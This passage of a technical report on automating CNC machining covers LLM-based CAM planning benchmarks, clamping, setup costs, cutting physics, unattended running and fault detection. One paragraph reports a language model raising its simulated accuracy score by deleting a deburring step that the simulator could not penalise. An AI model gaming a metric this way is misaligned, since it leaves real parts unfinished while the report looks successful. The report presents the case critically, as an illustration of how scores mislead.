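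### How MillBill makes a program

MillBill, the system the Moscow paper is named after, instead uses a language model to make the machining decisions and conventional software to calculate every coordinate. The language model is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that a shop could run on its own computers without sending a customer's design to an outside company.

For the plate, MillBill would start from the B-rep, the block, the material and any notes from the drawing. A neural network called AAGNet labels each face as part of a hole, pocket, slot or other feature, and ordinary code measures the feature's dimensions in the CAD model. The language model interprets the notes. If a note specifies a 25 mm bore to H7, the software matches it to holes of that size, and the plan includes boring or reaming after drilling.

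The software next chooses the setups from six directions, one for each side of the block. The cutter has a limited length and sits in a holder 40 mm wide, so it can't always reach a surface that is visible from a given side. The holder extends 15 mm beyond a 10 mm cutter all round, so the cutter must stick out at least 30 mm to reach the bottom of a narrow pocket 30 mm deep without the holder hitting the top of the part. MillBill checks this for every tool in its library. It starts with the side from which the cutters can reach the most unwanted metal, with a slight preference for the top, and adds other sides until another would let the cutters reach very little more.

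For each setup, the software drafts a plan that follows standard shop practice. The language model can then change the operations, their order, the tools and the cutting parameters. Each tool must be one of the 75 in the library, and the speeds must be within the machine's range. If a sequence breaks a hard rule, for example by finishing a surface before roughing it, the software repairs the sequence.

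The software then computes the toolpaths, partly with FreeCAD, and writes the G-code. It simulates the cut and checks 600,000 points on the part's surface for metal that the program left behind or cut away by mistake. It adds passes where a smaller cutter could remove leftover metal, and it reports the remaining errors to the language model, which can then switch a tool, change a depth or drop operations. MillBill makes up to three attempts per setup and keeps the best one. The whole process took an average of 16 minutes per part.

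### The 100-part test

The developers tested MillBill on 100 parts from GrabCAD, an online library of CAD models, in materials that included aluminium, steel and titanium. Ninety of the parts needed more than one setup. For comparison, they gave the same parts, materials and tool library to agents they had built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had to write their own geometry and toolpath code. The score is the share of a part's surface that ends up within a given distance of the design.

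| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface within 0.05 mm | Parts scoring 100.0% at 0.1 mm | Parts below 90% at 0.1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 89.3% | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 94.3% | 90.2% | 29 of 99 | 18 of 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 83.0% | 78.9% | 14 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

The conditions were not equal, because MillBill could correct itself using the same simulator and measure that later produced its score, while the Astra and Opus agents got no feedback on their programs. Those agents also had a budget of $2 and 80 turns per part, at medium reasoning effort. With only one attempt per setup, which makes the comparison fairer, MillBill scored 95.6%, just over one point ahead of Astra. Feedback alone was not enough, though. When Qwen3.8-27B had to write its own code, it got two rounds of feedback from the simulator and still averaged 7.9% on the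 82 parts for which it produced a valid program, less than the uncut blocks would have scored.

Conventional algorithms account for nearly all of MillBill's score. When the developers removed the language model and ran the standard plan with the software's own corrections, the score was 97.0%. Adding the model improved 43 parts and made 23 worse, for an average gain of about a third of a percentage point. The model may contribute more in areas the score leaves out, such as choosing operations for threads and fits, but there is no evidence of this yet.

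One of the model's successful corrections also shows how a score can mislead. The first program for one part cut into 7.5% of its surface, and the model fixed this by deleting the deburring operation, which raised the score from 92.5% to 99.9%. The simulator does not produce burrs, so the deletion did not lower the score, but a real part would probably still need deburring.

As with the overlap scores for CAD models, a score of 97.4% does not mean that 97.4% of the parts came out right. Leaving aside pockets and threads, the walls of one bore make up less than 4% of the plate's surface, so if that bore were half a millimetre too large all round, the plate would be scrap but would still score 96%. Some parts with imperfect scores would be easy to rescue, because most of MillBill's errors were leftover metal, which another pass can remove. Metal cut away by mistake cannot be replaced.

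The Astra agent scored higher than MillBill on 52 parts, lower on 42 and the same on five, with one part unscored. Its average was still lower because its failures were much worse, including one part with only 1.1% of the surface within tolerance. According to *MillBill*, the code-writing agents mostly went wrong when converting coordinates for setups from the side or allowing for the size of the tool. A simulator would expose these kinds of mistakes, so an Astra agent with access to one would probably do considerably better, but nobody has published that comparison.

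Accuracy is a bigger problem for the plate. The drawing allows a bore's diameter to vary within a range of 0.021 mm, but in the main test a bore could be almost 0.2 mm too large or too small in diameter and still pass at every point. Even a tolerance of 0.05 mm is far too coarse for this part. The Astra agent was slightly ahead at that tolerance, although both systems had planned for 0.1 mm and might have done better if the developers had asked for greater accuracy.

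The parts were cut only in simulation, where tools do not bend, vibrate or wear, so a program that meets the tolerance there may miss it when cutting real metal. The developers also excluded any part where more than a tiny volume was out of reach of a three-axis cutter. For the fairly ordinary parts that remain, however, an agent with a $2 budget can now write its own CAM code from scratch and usually produce a program that is roughly right.

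### Learning from machining records

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of data more directly in *CNCGEN*. They generated about 50,000 complete synthetic machining records and trained a neural network on them. Each record contains a part, the operations and toolpaths that produce it, and the shape of the remaining metal after every step. The network recognises the part's features, proposes a sequence of operations and then generates one toolpath at a time, updating its estimate of what is left to cut as it goes.

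For a more realistic test, they collected over 2,000 records of actual machining on laboratory machines. Fifty experts, including engineers and machinists, helped review them, and 800 were good enough to use. The archives Andy has in mind might need a similar amount of sorting before a model could learn much from them.

The network was trained only on synthetic parts, and it did worse on the real records. Its main score, F1, combines how much of the unwanted metal the program removed with how much of the removed metal was unwanted, and a perfect program scores 1. The average fell from 0.90 on synthetic parts to 0.81 on real ones, and the share of unwanted metal left behind rose from 4% to 18%. These results are still encouraging for a network trained without real examples. They don't measure machining precision, because the evaluation divides each part into cells 4 mm wide, which makes a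 25 mm bore only about six cells across.

Zhou and colleagues also tried generating toolpaths without information about the metal left by earlier cuts. The network still predicted the whole sequence of operations correctly for about 83% of parts, almost the same as before, but F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.31. So a list of operations can be correct even when the toolpaths would ruin the part, which is a reason to be cautious about tests based only on a written plan.

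Neither CNCGEN nor MillBill solves the clamping problem that Gemini failed to solve on the brass part. MillBill chooses setups by what the cutters can reach, without checking whether a vice or clamp could hold the part in those orientations. It also doesn't check the toolpaths for collisions with whatever holds the part. A program for the plate could therefore get a perfect score in simulation but drive the cutter into the vice on its first real run.

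## Holding the part and setting up the machine

A program that is perfect in simulation works in the shop only if the block is in the programmed position and does not move or bend while the cutter pushes on it. The right tools must also be in the machine, and their lengths must be stored in its control. Somebody has to do all this before the first cut, and for a small batch this setup can take as long as the cutting.

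### Locating and clamping the block

A loose block can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, so it has six degrees of freedom. Machinists usually remove them with the 3-2-1 principle. Three contact points under the largest face fix the block's height and stop it from tilting. Two more along a long side fix its front-to-back position and stop it from turning on the table, and one at the end fixes its left-to-right position. A fourth point underneath often makes the block less steady, because a slightly uneven face will rock on four supports.

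For the plate, the machinist might bolt two vices to the table side by side. The jaws of an ordinary vice are about 150 mm wide, so with only one vice both bores would overhang it. The block rests on parallels, ground steel strips that serve as the three points underneath. The parallels can't run under the bores, because the program sends the boring bar 1 mm below the block. The vices' fixed jaws serve as the two points at the side, and a small stop touches the end. The moving jaws press the block against the fixed ones.

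A sawn block has no accurate faces yet, so the machinist can't position it by the datums on the drawing, which would be ideal. In the first setup, the machinist rests the block on its flattest raw faces instead, and the program starts by milling a clean face on top. The machine can bore both holes in the same clamping, so the holes and the new face are accurate relative to each other even if the block sits a little crooked.

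The clamps have to hold the plate against the cutter, but they also squeeze it. A force of 20 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of two tonnes, spread along 150 mm of the plate would narrow it by about 4 micrometres. A round bore cut while the plate was clamped would go out of round by about 5 micrometres once the machinist opened the vice. That is a quarter of the bore's permitted range, which is tolerable.

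Thin parts tolerate a much narrower range of clamping force. In *Study on Residual Stresses and Deformations in Turning of Aerospace Thin-Web Gears*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) turned steel gears whose web, the disc between the hub and the teeth, was only 5 mm thick. They compared five clamping forces between 1,200 and 1,800 newtons. Below 1,350 newtons, the gear slipped and chattered. Above 1,650, the cut was steadier, but the inner part of the web bent about 11% more. For that gear and those cutting conditions only, the usable range was about 10% either side of 1,500 newtons. A machinist tightening an ordinary chuck by hand has no readout of the force and judges it by feel.

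### Offsets, tool lengths and the first plate

The machine's control tracks the position of its own axes, but somebody has to give it the position of the block. The machinist puts a touch probe in the spindle and touches it to the block's top, side and end. The control then stores the corner's position as a work offset, which the program calls up with the code G54. If the corner is at -412.300 mm on the machine's left-right scale, the program's X25 sends the spindle to -387.300 and X275 to -137.300. An error in the offset would move both bores by the same amount and leave their spacing at 250 mm.

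Each tool sticks out of the spindle by a different length, so the machinist measures them all, either against a sensor in the machine or on a separate instrument called a presetter. A small error makes a pocket too deep or too shallow. With a large error, such as a long drill in a slot listed in the control as holding a short one, the machine may drive the tool into the block or the vice at full speed.

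The machinist therefore runs the first plate cautiously, with the fast moves slowed down and the program advancing one line at a time. Before each approach, they compare the remaining distance shown on the screen with the actual gap under the tool. They also set the boring head at this stage, using trial cuts that leave the bores slightly too small. With only five blocks on hand, ruining one plate would leave the order a plate short, whereas losing one in a run of 5,000 would matter little.

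After all five plates have been through the first setup, the machinist rearranges the workholding for the other side. The milled face now goes down and becomes the main datum. A chip 0.1 mm thick under one end would make the plate 0.1 mm thicker at one end than at the other, so the machinist has to clean away any chips first. The machinist can locate the plate sideways with pins in the two finished bores. One pin is round, and the other is usually diamond-shaped, with clearance along the line between the bores so that the plate still fits if the bore spacing is slightly off. The face and the two pins together again fix all six degrees of freedom.

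The machinist can turn the plate over side over side or end over end, and it will fit on the pins either way. If they choose the wrong way, the pockets and threads on the second side will be rotated by half a turn. The G-code doesn't prevent this, so the programmer has to show the orientation on the instruction sheet, and the machinist has to follow it.

### The cost of a changeover

The eight hours of preparation assumed earlier included planning, programming and getting the metal. Suppose setup alone takes 90 minutes for both sides and cutting takes 20 minutes per plate. For five plates, the machine time per plate is 90/5 + 20 = 38 minutes, almost half of it setup. For 5,000 plates, setup adds about one second per plate, so the machine time per plate is about 20 minutes.

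These figures are invented, but shops report similar ones. The US trade magazine Modern Machine Shop defines setup time in its annual survey as the interval between the last good piece of one run and the first good piece of the next. The magazine's *What It Takes to Be a Top Shop* (2014) gives a median of 37 minutes for the best-performing fifth of 407 shops and an hour for the others. If each side of the plate counts as one changeover, total setup time is 74 minutes or two hours. These numbers are old and come from the shops themselves. In the magazine's *2025 MMS Custom Report Sample* (2025), however, a shop with a 30-minute setup ranks at the 81st percentile, so setups don't seem to have become much faster.

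The same document suggests that a typical batch is 50 to 100 parts. At that size, a 90-minute setup adds one or two minutes per part, so a batch of five plates is close to the worst case. But prototypes and parts for new machines tend to come in small batches like the five plates.

In Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops Executive Summary* (2015), the median shop reported that its machines were cutting for 70% of the time they were up, and a fifth of shops reported 40% or less. Automatic monitoring gives much lower figures. According to Modern Machine Shop's *Can Sharing CNC Data Lift the Machining Industry?*, the monitoring company MachineMetrics finds that machines run about 25% of the time, while most of its customers had assumed at least 60%. The Fabricator's *Solving low rates of machine utilization in the metal fabrication shop* reports that the company's customers, some of which work with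 sheet metal, averaged 28% in 2021.

MachineMetrics sells a remedy for idle machines, so it has an interest in finding them. But the figures may conflict less than they appear to, because they may measure different things. The 2015 survey also found that the median shop had its machines in production for 10 hours a day. A machine that cuts for 70% of those 10 hours cuts for 29% of the full day. Setup accounts for only some of the idle time, since machines also sit idle overnight and when operators or material are unavailable. Still, if automation could set up and feed the machines day and night, existing ones could probably make two or three times as many parts.

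### Why small batches resist automation

In a long production run, the repeated job is loading identical parts. Suppose loading takes a person four minutes per plate, and an engineer could design and build a dedicated fixture and loader in 40 hours. After 600 plates, the fixture and loader would have saved as much time as the engineer spent on them.

In a high-mix shop, a fixture and loader built for one order would be useless for the next. As Modern Machine Shop put it in February 2026, "Job shops don't mass produce parts — they mass produce setups." To replace the machinist, a shop would need a system that can work out how to hold a part nobody has made before, find or build the workholding, and detect when the part isn't seated properly.

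Shops reduce the work in several ways, the most effective of which is probably to do it outside the machine. A pallet is a removable base that carries the workholding and the part. Zero-point clamps in the machine table grip studs under the pallet and pull it into the same position every time, typically within a few micrometres. While the machine cuts one pallet's part, a person can load the next pallet at a separate station. If 75 of the 90 minutes move to that station, the machine time per plate falls from 38 minutes to 23.

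A pallet pool stores loaded pallets and feeds them to the machines automatically. Modern Machine Shop's *Inside the Top Shops Program* (2025) describes one at Aerotech Machining in Georgia, where two operators run three machines with 44 pallets and 400 tools. Industrial Production's *Clamping technology* reports that the German company Fette Compacting moved its setups outside the machines and now runs three automated five-axis machines more efficiently than it ran five manually loaded ones.

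The machine is idle much less in these systems, but a new part takes nearly as much human work as before. In the example, someone still spends 90 minutes preparing five plates. Pallets save that labour mainly on repeat orders, because the shop can leave the fixture on its pallet and the measured tools in the magazine. A large pool of pallets also lets people prepare a day's work in advance, so the machines can run overnight.

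Standard workholding reduces the human work. If every part goes into the same kind of vice, the machinist has less to design, and a robot can do some of the loading. This works only for parts that suit the vice. FMV, a shop that makes batches of 10 to 50, expected robot-loaded vices to cover a little over half of its work, according to All About Industries' *Economically manufacture variously sized series*. The shop holds its cooling plates by vacuum, on fixtures that can't go on pallets. Fastems, which sells pallet systems, also concedes in *The top fixture design tips for automated machining* that standard components leave less room to adapt to awkward shapes.

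Probing makes it less important to place the block exactly. Once the probe has measured the block's position and angle, the control can shift and rotate the program to match. But a three-axis machine can't correct for a tilted block this way, and probing doesn't show whether the clamps are tight.

Robots can also find parts by touch, though much less accurately. The method in *From swept contact to pose* (2026) had an average error of 0.03 mm in simulation but 0.42 mm and almost four degrees in real tests. The 0.42 mm error is about 17 times the tolerance on the plate's bore spacing. By comparison, the laser that Chen, Tong and colleagues mounted on their lathe agreed with a coordinate measuring machine to about 0.004 mm. The touch method might still be good enough for putting an oversize raw block into a vice, where the jaws would straighten it and the machine's probe could then measure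 it properly.

Five-axis machines can also tilt and rotate the part or the cutter, so they can reach five sides of a block in one clamping and avoid some setups. This could save many setups. *MillBill* used 430 for its 100 test parts, though a good programmer might have used fewer. With only one setup, from above, the share of the surface within 0.1 mm fell from 97% to 66%. On a five-axis machine, the machinist could hold the plate by one long edge and cut both large faces without turning it over, which would remove the risk of misaligning them. The gripped edge would still need a second clamping, and the vice would have to leave room for the cutter to approach from the side.

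### Software that designs fixtures

Engineers have worked on automatic fixture design for decades. Kang, Rong and colleagues wrote in *Computer‐aided fixture design verification* (2002) that computers could already generate fixture configurations automatically. Müller, Rödel and Krebs reviewed the literature in *Automated Fixture Planning in Milling Processes* (2023) and reported no known tool for automated fixture planning. They considered the lack of such a tool an obstacle to using loading robots for small batches.

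Both statements can be true, because a program that generates fixtures for some parts is still far from a tool that a shop can use for any part it receives. Müller and colleagues found significant progress in using simulation to evaluate and improve fixtures, but existing methods were weaker at choosing suitable clamping devices.

Placing the supports is the better-developed part. In *Optimization Method of Floating Fixture Layout for Distortion Control*, for example, the software calculates how far a thin beam will bend during milling. If the beam would bend too far, the software adds another pair of supports, finds the best positions and recalculates until the bending is within the limit. *Design and Optimization of Modular Fixture Using Finite Element Method* (Ahmad, 2025) similarly uses simulation to choose the number and position of supports and clamps for cylindrical parts. Such calculations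 depend on good estimates of the cutting forces and the friction at each contact.

Two recent papers describe fixtures for parts that are hard to hold without distortion. *Chatter suppression in thin walled part machining* (2025) reports that a flexible fixture with optimised clamping positions reduced vibration by 90% in a case study on a thin-walled blade. *Design of a Fixture for Additively Manufactured Workpieces Using Topology Optimization* (2025) proposes 3D-printing a dedicated fixture for each part and gluing the part to it, which avoids high clamping forces and is meant to make the design independent of the operator's skill. Job shops more often need an adequate way to hold an ordinary bracket with the equipment they already have.

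Machine builders are trying to automate the assembly of fixtures too. Home of Welding's *Clamping Solutions for Any Batch Size* (2025) carries the German company Schwäbische Werkzeugmaschinen's announcement of Sfix, a system that assembles modular fixtures automatically, including for small batches. This would automate a step that design software leaves manual, but a product announcement is weak evidence of how many kinds of part the fixtures can hold.

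Language models might help choose clamps, which takes a lot of catalogue knowledge and rules of thumb. *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of simulated workplace tasks for AI agents, includes a fixture-design job. The agent receives a CAD model, datum records and limits on the fixture's size, and has to produce two different ways to locate and clamp the part, with editable geometry and calculations. The files don't make clear whether the part's pin holes may serve as locators, and a machinist would have to ask the same question about the plate's bores. An 18-point rubric determines the grade. The load and the friction coefficient are made up, and nobody builds the fixture, so a good grade would show only that an agent can produce a plausible design. In a more informative test, a model would design fixtures for a hundred ordinary parts using a shop's existing equipment, and a machinist would then clamp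 and cut the parts.

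## What happens during the cut

Simulations such as MillBill's treat cutting as pure geometry. Real metal pushes the cutter aside, warms up, and sometimes bends once the material next to it is cut away. On most jobs an operator is there to notice when this spoils a part, and a shop that wants to run without an operator needs another way to detect the damage.

### Force and bending

Engineers usually estimate the cutting force with a model that Otto Kienzle published in 1952:

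*F* = *k* *b* *h*¹⁻ᵐ

Here *b* is the width of the chip and *h* its thickness, both in millimetres. The constants *k* and *m* come from cutting tests on the material, and *k* is the force in newtons needed to cut a chip 1 mm wide and 1 mm thick. For an aluminium alloy, 700 and 0.25 are typical values. A tooth that cuts 2 mm deep and takes a chip 0.08 mm thick then needs about 210 newtons. Halving the chip's thickness reduces the force by only 40%, so a thin chip needs more force relative to its thickness than a thick one. Steel needs two or three times as much force as aluminium.

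*MillBill* uses this model to estimate spindle power. The same force also bends the cutter, roughly like a cantilever, a rod held at one end and pushed sideways at the other:

*deflection* = *F L*³ / (3 *E I*)

*L* is the length sticking out of the holder, *E* is the stiffness of the material, and *I* is π*d*⁴/64 for a round rod of diameter *d*. A 10 mm cutter of solid carbide, with *E* about 600 gigapascals, bends about 14 micrometres under 200 newtons if it sticks out 40 mm. At 60 mm, it bends about 49 micrometres.

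These figures understate the bending because they are for a smooth rod in a perfectly rigid holder. Real cutters have grooves to carry the chips away. If the grooves made the cutter only as stiff as an 8 mm rod, it would bend 2.4 times as far, and the holder and spindle would add some movement. A programmer therefore wants the shortest cutter that can reach the bottom of the pocket.

The usual remedy is to leave a little metal when roughing and remove it in a light finishing pass, which bends the cutter less because the bending is proportional to the force. The machinist can also correct any error that repeats. For example, they can take a trial cut in the plate's bore, measure it, and adjust for the error. The measurement already includes the effect of the boring bar's bending, so they don't need to calculate it. The correction works until something changes, such as the sharpness of the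 tool.

### Heat

Aluminium expands by about 23.6 micrometres per metre for each degree Celsius it warms. Suppose the plate is 5 degrees above the standard measuring temperature of 20 °C when the machine bores the two holes exactly 250 mm apart. As the plate cools to 20 °C, the distance between the holes shrinks by 0.25 × 23.6 × 5, or about 30 micrometres. The drawing allows an error of 25 micrometres, so the plate is scrap.

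It doesn't take much heat to do this. By Kienzle's formula, milling 300 cubic centimetres out of the block takes about 400 kilojoules of work, nearly all of which turns into heat. The chips and coolant carry most of it away, but if just 2 or 3% stayed in the plate, it would warm by about 5 degrees. A touch probe on the machine would measure the plate while it was still warm and read 250 mm, so it would not reveal the problem. It is safer to do the roughing first, let the plate cool and bore the holes last.

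The machine expands too. If its steel measuring scales warmed by the same 5 degrees as the plate, they would stretch about half as much, and the spacing would be only 15 micrometres short. The machine's temperature therefore matters on long runs. Production Machining's *Monitoring improves machine up time and shop efficiency* argues that running through breaks and into the night improves quality by keeping the machine thermally stable. Dan Hogge, who manages a shop in South Carolina, reports in Modern Machine Shop's *From Aggravation to Lights-Out Production* that temperatures change considerably during an unattended shift. Both claims are plausible, since a machine that never stops doesn't have to warm up each morning, but the building still cools at night. Hogge's most stable machines were some of his oldest, and the shop now knows which ones it can trust to hold its tightest tolerances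 overnight.

### Chatter

Chatter starts when one tooth leaves a slightly wavy surface and the next tooth cuts through the waves. If the second tooth vibrates out of step with them, the chip alternates between thick and thin. The force then rises and falls, which feeds the vibration. Chatter spoils the surface and, according to *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining* (2026), significantly shortens tool life.

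Engineers predict chatter with a stability diagram, which shows spindle speed along the bottom and depth of cut up the side. A curve separates the quiet cuts below it from the chattering cuts above. The curve looks like a row of U-shapes that meet in tall, narrow peaks. At the speed under a peak, the machine can cut much deeper without chattering than it can at slightly different speeds. Cuts shallower than the bottoms of the U-shapes are quiet at any speed.

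The deepest cuts without chatter are possible at peaks in the range of spindle speeds, where the cutter vibrates close to a whole number of times between one tooth and the next. Each tooth then follows the waves the previous tooth left. If a three-toothed cutter naturally vibrates 1,200 times per second, there are peaks near 6,000, 8,000 and 12,000 rpm. At 8,000 rpm, 400 teeth pass every second, so the cutter vibrates three times per tooth. A machinist who hears chatter at 7,000 rpm might therefore stop it by increasing the speed to about 8,000 rpm.

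Even without chatter, the regular push of the teeth can make the cutter vibrate enough to leave a wall in the wrong place. The resulting surface location error is often large near the same peaks that allow deep cuts, so it makes sense to analyse this error and chatter together, as *Unified and Efficient Analysis of Machining Chatter and Surface Location Error* (2026) does.

A stability diagram applies to one combination of machine, holder, tool and part. If the machinist lets the cutter stick out another 10 mm, every peak moves. To draw a new diagram, an engineer typically taps the cutter with an instrumented hammer and records how it vibrates, or makes a series of test cuts. *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining* describes how a computer can run chatter experiments automatically, using power, current, torque and acceleration readings from the machine's built-in sensors. An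 AI running a shop could collect this data without adding sensors if the machine's control gives it access.

### Wear, chips and hidden stress

Every cutter wears out, and speed matters more than anything else. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, summarised his cutting tests in the early twentieth century as

*v T*ⁿ = *C*

where *v* is the cutting speed, *T* is how long the edge lasts, and *n* and *C* are constants for a given tool and material. For carbide tools, *n* is often around 0.25, which means that tool life falls with the fourth power of speed. Suppose a cutter lasts an hour in steel at 150 metres per minute. At 180 it lasts 29 minutes, and at 120 almost two and a half hours. A job that takes ten hours at 150 would use ten cutters. At 120 it would take twelve and a half hours but need only six, so it often makes sense to slow down when nobody is there to change them.

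Wear hardly matters for the five plates, which take less than two hours of cutting in a soft alloy. On a longer run, the worn edge needs more force, the cutter bends further, and the parts slowly drift out of size. Taylor's equation describes only this gradual wear, but a cutter can also chip without warning at any age.

Chips packed into a deep hole can snap a drill. Aluminium tends to come off in long strings and sometimes welds itself to the cutting edge. Burrs form where the cutting edge leaves the metal, because the last sliver has nothing behind it and bends over instead of breaking off. They get bigger as the cutter gets duller.

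Residual stress is harder to see. Rolled and extruded metal contains internal stresses that balance across its thickness. Milling away one side upsets the balance, and the part bows when the machinist opens the vice. A stress of 10 newtons per square millimetre is about 4% of what would permanently deform 6061 aluminium. If the top 10 mm of the block held that much stress, removing the layer would bow the plate by about 0.14 mm over its length. Some suppliers stretch the metal to relieve the stress. Machinists also rough-cut both sides, let the part move and then make the finishing cuts, but each plate would then need an extra clamping.

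### Replacing the operator's eyes and ears

An operator deals with most of these problems easily, by listening for chatter, clearing chips, changing a dull cutter or adjusting an offset. An unattended machine can do some of this with a few fairly simple instruments.

The cheapest way to monitor a cut is to measure the current in the spindle motor, which shows the load on the tool. The control records the load during a good cut and stops the machine if the load later rises too far, which suggests a dull tool or a collision. A load that is too low suggests that the tool has broken off. This works better for large cutters than for a 1 mm drill, which adds so little load that the control may not detect its absence. Adaptive feed control uses the same signal to slow the feed where there is a lot of metal and speed it up where there is little. This can protect the cutter if the block is oversized,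 but a dull cutter still has to be sharpened or replaced.

A laser or touch sensor can check the length of each tool after use. The check detects a break too late to save that cut, but soon enough to stop the next tool from trying to enter a hole that was never drilled. The control can then switch to a sister tool, an identical spare in the magazine, if somebody has loaded one.

Probing the part between cuts lets the machine correct its own size errors. Fabco-Air, a Florida manufacturer of pneumatic parts, measures each part after it is finished, according to Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). A robot shows the part to cameras, and the lathe uses their measurements to adjust for wear or shut down if a tool has broken. To make such corrections to the plate's bores, the shop would need a motorised boring head.

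### How long machines run alone

Hogge's shop makes turned parts from long bars that feed into the lathe automatically. On its first unattended night, a machine made 500 brass parts, a customer's entire order, without a fault. The shop then tried running other machines unattended and spent about six months fixing them. A bar feeder occasionally failed to trip a switch, a chip got stuck near a chuck, or a tool snapped. During the day an operator would clear such a fault within a minute or two and hardly anyone noticed, but at night it stopped production for hours.

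Hogge found that a process might have eight to ten rare faults of this kind. Modern Machine Shop points out that eight faults that each stop one run in 20 would leave only two runs in three uninterrupted. The shop fixed the faults one by one and now expects at least 80 unattended hours a week from most of its machines, and up to 100 from newer ones that can manage worn tools. Its staffed shift adds at most 45 hours. The shop employs 45 people and sells more than it did with 70, so the machines have replaced much of the labor but far from all of it.

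Handling finished parts can be as much of a problem as loading raw material. Precision Tool Technologies in Minnesota staffs one shift, five days a week, but runs bar-fed machines through nights and weekends. Modern Machine Shop's *In Lights-Out Machining, Part Loading Is Not the Problem* reports that the shop trusts its bar feeders completely but has more trouble with the finished parts.

Small batches make unattended running harder. SRPM, an Ohio job shop with 25 employees, considers most of its work unsuitable for it, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Where Is Your Wiggle Room?*, and some weeks manages only a few hours. The machining time per part also matters. Hard Milling Solutions, which mostly serves mould and die makers, runs two unattended shifts a day with programs that can last ten hours, so one block can keep a machine busy all night. The plates take only 20 minutes each, so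 a 14-hour night would require 42 of them, or other jobs, ready on pallets.

The best-known long runs are at FANUC, a Japanese company that makes robots and machine controls. Kusuda's *Direct input and output system* (2008) describes FANUC's system for 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing and attributes it to clever material handling as well as robots. *Machine Design* repeats the 30-day figure as "one estimate". FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* makes a more modest claim of long hours of unmanned machining, including nights and weekends, and shows people still assembling some machines alongside robots.

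Thirty days without a stop is a demanding target. With eight possible faults, each would have to occur less than once in about 4,700 nights for the factory to have a 95% chance of meeting it. A better approach is to let the system recover on its own. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes 13 cells that machine robot components, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. If a camera fails to find a part, the system automatically tries again. The factory makes the company's own components, so its engineers can keep improving the same processes for years. There doesn't seem to be a public log of how often any FANUC factory has run for 30 days, or of what stopped it sooner.

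Other long runs are also hard to verify. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports runs of up to 72 hours at DS3, a machine-tool factory that collects its chips automatically. Mazak, another machine-tool maker, set a target of 720 hours for a robot-loaded lathe at its British factory. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) reports that the lathe was making 300 parts a month from castings of up to 140 kg, but does not report that it had reached the target. The manager still had to plan for coolant levels, spare tools and chuck-jaw changes. Shafts with deep bores stayed on a lathe with an operator because chips might not clear.

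Running machines unattended for long hours is still unusual. According to AMT, the American machine-tool industry's trade association, the leading shops in the 2025 Top Shops survey ran their equipment for 15 hours a day, including both attended and unattended time. The other shops ran theirs for eight and a half hours, about one shift.

### Can software learn what a bad cut sounds like?

Fixed load limits miss many faults, so researchers have tried training neural networks on vibration data. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (Zeleny and Gawron, 2026) describes one of the more realistic tests, on an industrial broaching machine, which forces a long toothed tool through a part to cut the inside of a ring gear. Zeleny and Gawron turned the vibrations of each stroke into a picture of frequency over time and trained a network to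 reproduce 5,000 pictures of normal strokes. The network reproduces unusual strokes badly, and a large enough error raises an alarm.

On later strokes from the same machine, the best version of the network caught 91% of the abnormal ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are rather uncertain, because they are consistent with a test set of only 22 abnormal strokes, of which the network caught 20. About 1% of all strokes were abnormal. At those rates, a machine making 500 parts a night would miss one abnormal stroke and stop for one false alarm about every two nights. This might be good enough to be useful, but one of the researchers had labelled the strokes by looking at the same kind of picture the network used, and nobody checked whether the gears were bad. A much simpler statistical method did about as well overall, catching fewer abnormal strokes but raising no false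 alarms.

The approach did less well on public data from a lathe. After retraining, the same scoring method detected 73% of the chatter on average, with large differences between runs.

Monitoring software also has to handle differences between machines. Li, Sano and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, studied three machines that nominally did the same job and found that detectors worked better on an unfamiliar machine after software had filtered out the differences between individual machines. New products cause similar trouble. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) uses the example of metal rolling to warn that software can mistake a new or rare product for a failure and stop production. If the software adapts too readily, it can come to treat a real failure as normal. A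 high-mix shop would face this problem with almost every order. After the first plate, the monitor would have only one example of a normal cut to use in checking the remaining four plates.

Detecting wear also does not settle whether to change the tool. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network that classifies wear with a language model that writes a report and recommends what to do. The classifier scored 98% on a standard set of milling records, an easier test than monitoring tools in a working shop. Experienced CNC engineers preferred the language model's reports to those from fixed templates, but a better template removed most of the difference. The language model was mainly useful for organising the evidence, and ordinary software could do much of that.

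### When the alarm comes

At Fabco-Air, an alarm used to phone someone in the middle of the night, and that person had to drive in and restart the machine. Operators now check an app to decide whether the trip is worthwhile. If the machine had only two hours of work left, they may stay home.

Someone who does go in has to find out what happened before restarting anything. They look for the broken piece of the tool, check whether the part is still usable, and try to work out whether wear or something else broke the cutter. Then they fit a new cutter and measure its length. At Hard Milling Solutions, it is often hard to find where in the program the tool failed, because the control goes back to the beginning after an alarm. Modern Machine Shop's *Broken-Up Programs Limit Broken Tools* explains that the shop splits a ten-hour program into segments of about an hour, with a laser check after each,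 so that its staff have only one segment to search.

Restarting a program partway through is also risky. If the boring bar chipped in the plate's second bore, the machinist couldn't simply restart at the line containing X275, because the machine would also need the spindle, tool-length and boring instructions that come before it. A mistake can cause a crash, so the machinist watches the first few moves as carefully as on a new job.

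An AI system with access to the camera feeds, the program and the load records could probably do much of the diagnosis at any hour, but a person would still have to pull out the broken tool or clear the chips. Even a short visit can increase output substantially. On some of Hogge's jobs, the carousel that collects finished parts fills up after four hours, and an employee who stops by to empty it gets another four hours of production.

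## Robots that load, finish and assemble

People still do many jobs by hand around a machine that cuts by itself. They load blocks, clear chips, pull out broken tools, change vice jaws, file off burrs, assemble the finished parts and repair the machine. Robots have done some of this work for decades, mostly where the same motion works every time. Newer robots use camera images to determine their movements. Some now work in factories, usually on simple jobs and often more slowly than people.

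### Why a new part needs a new program

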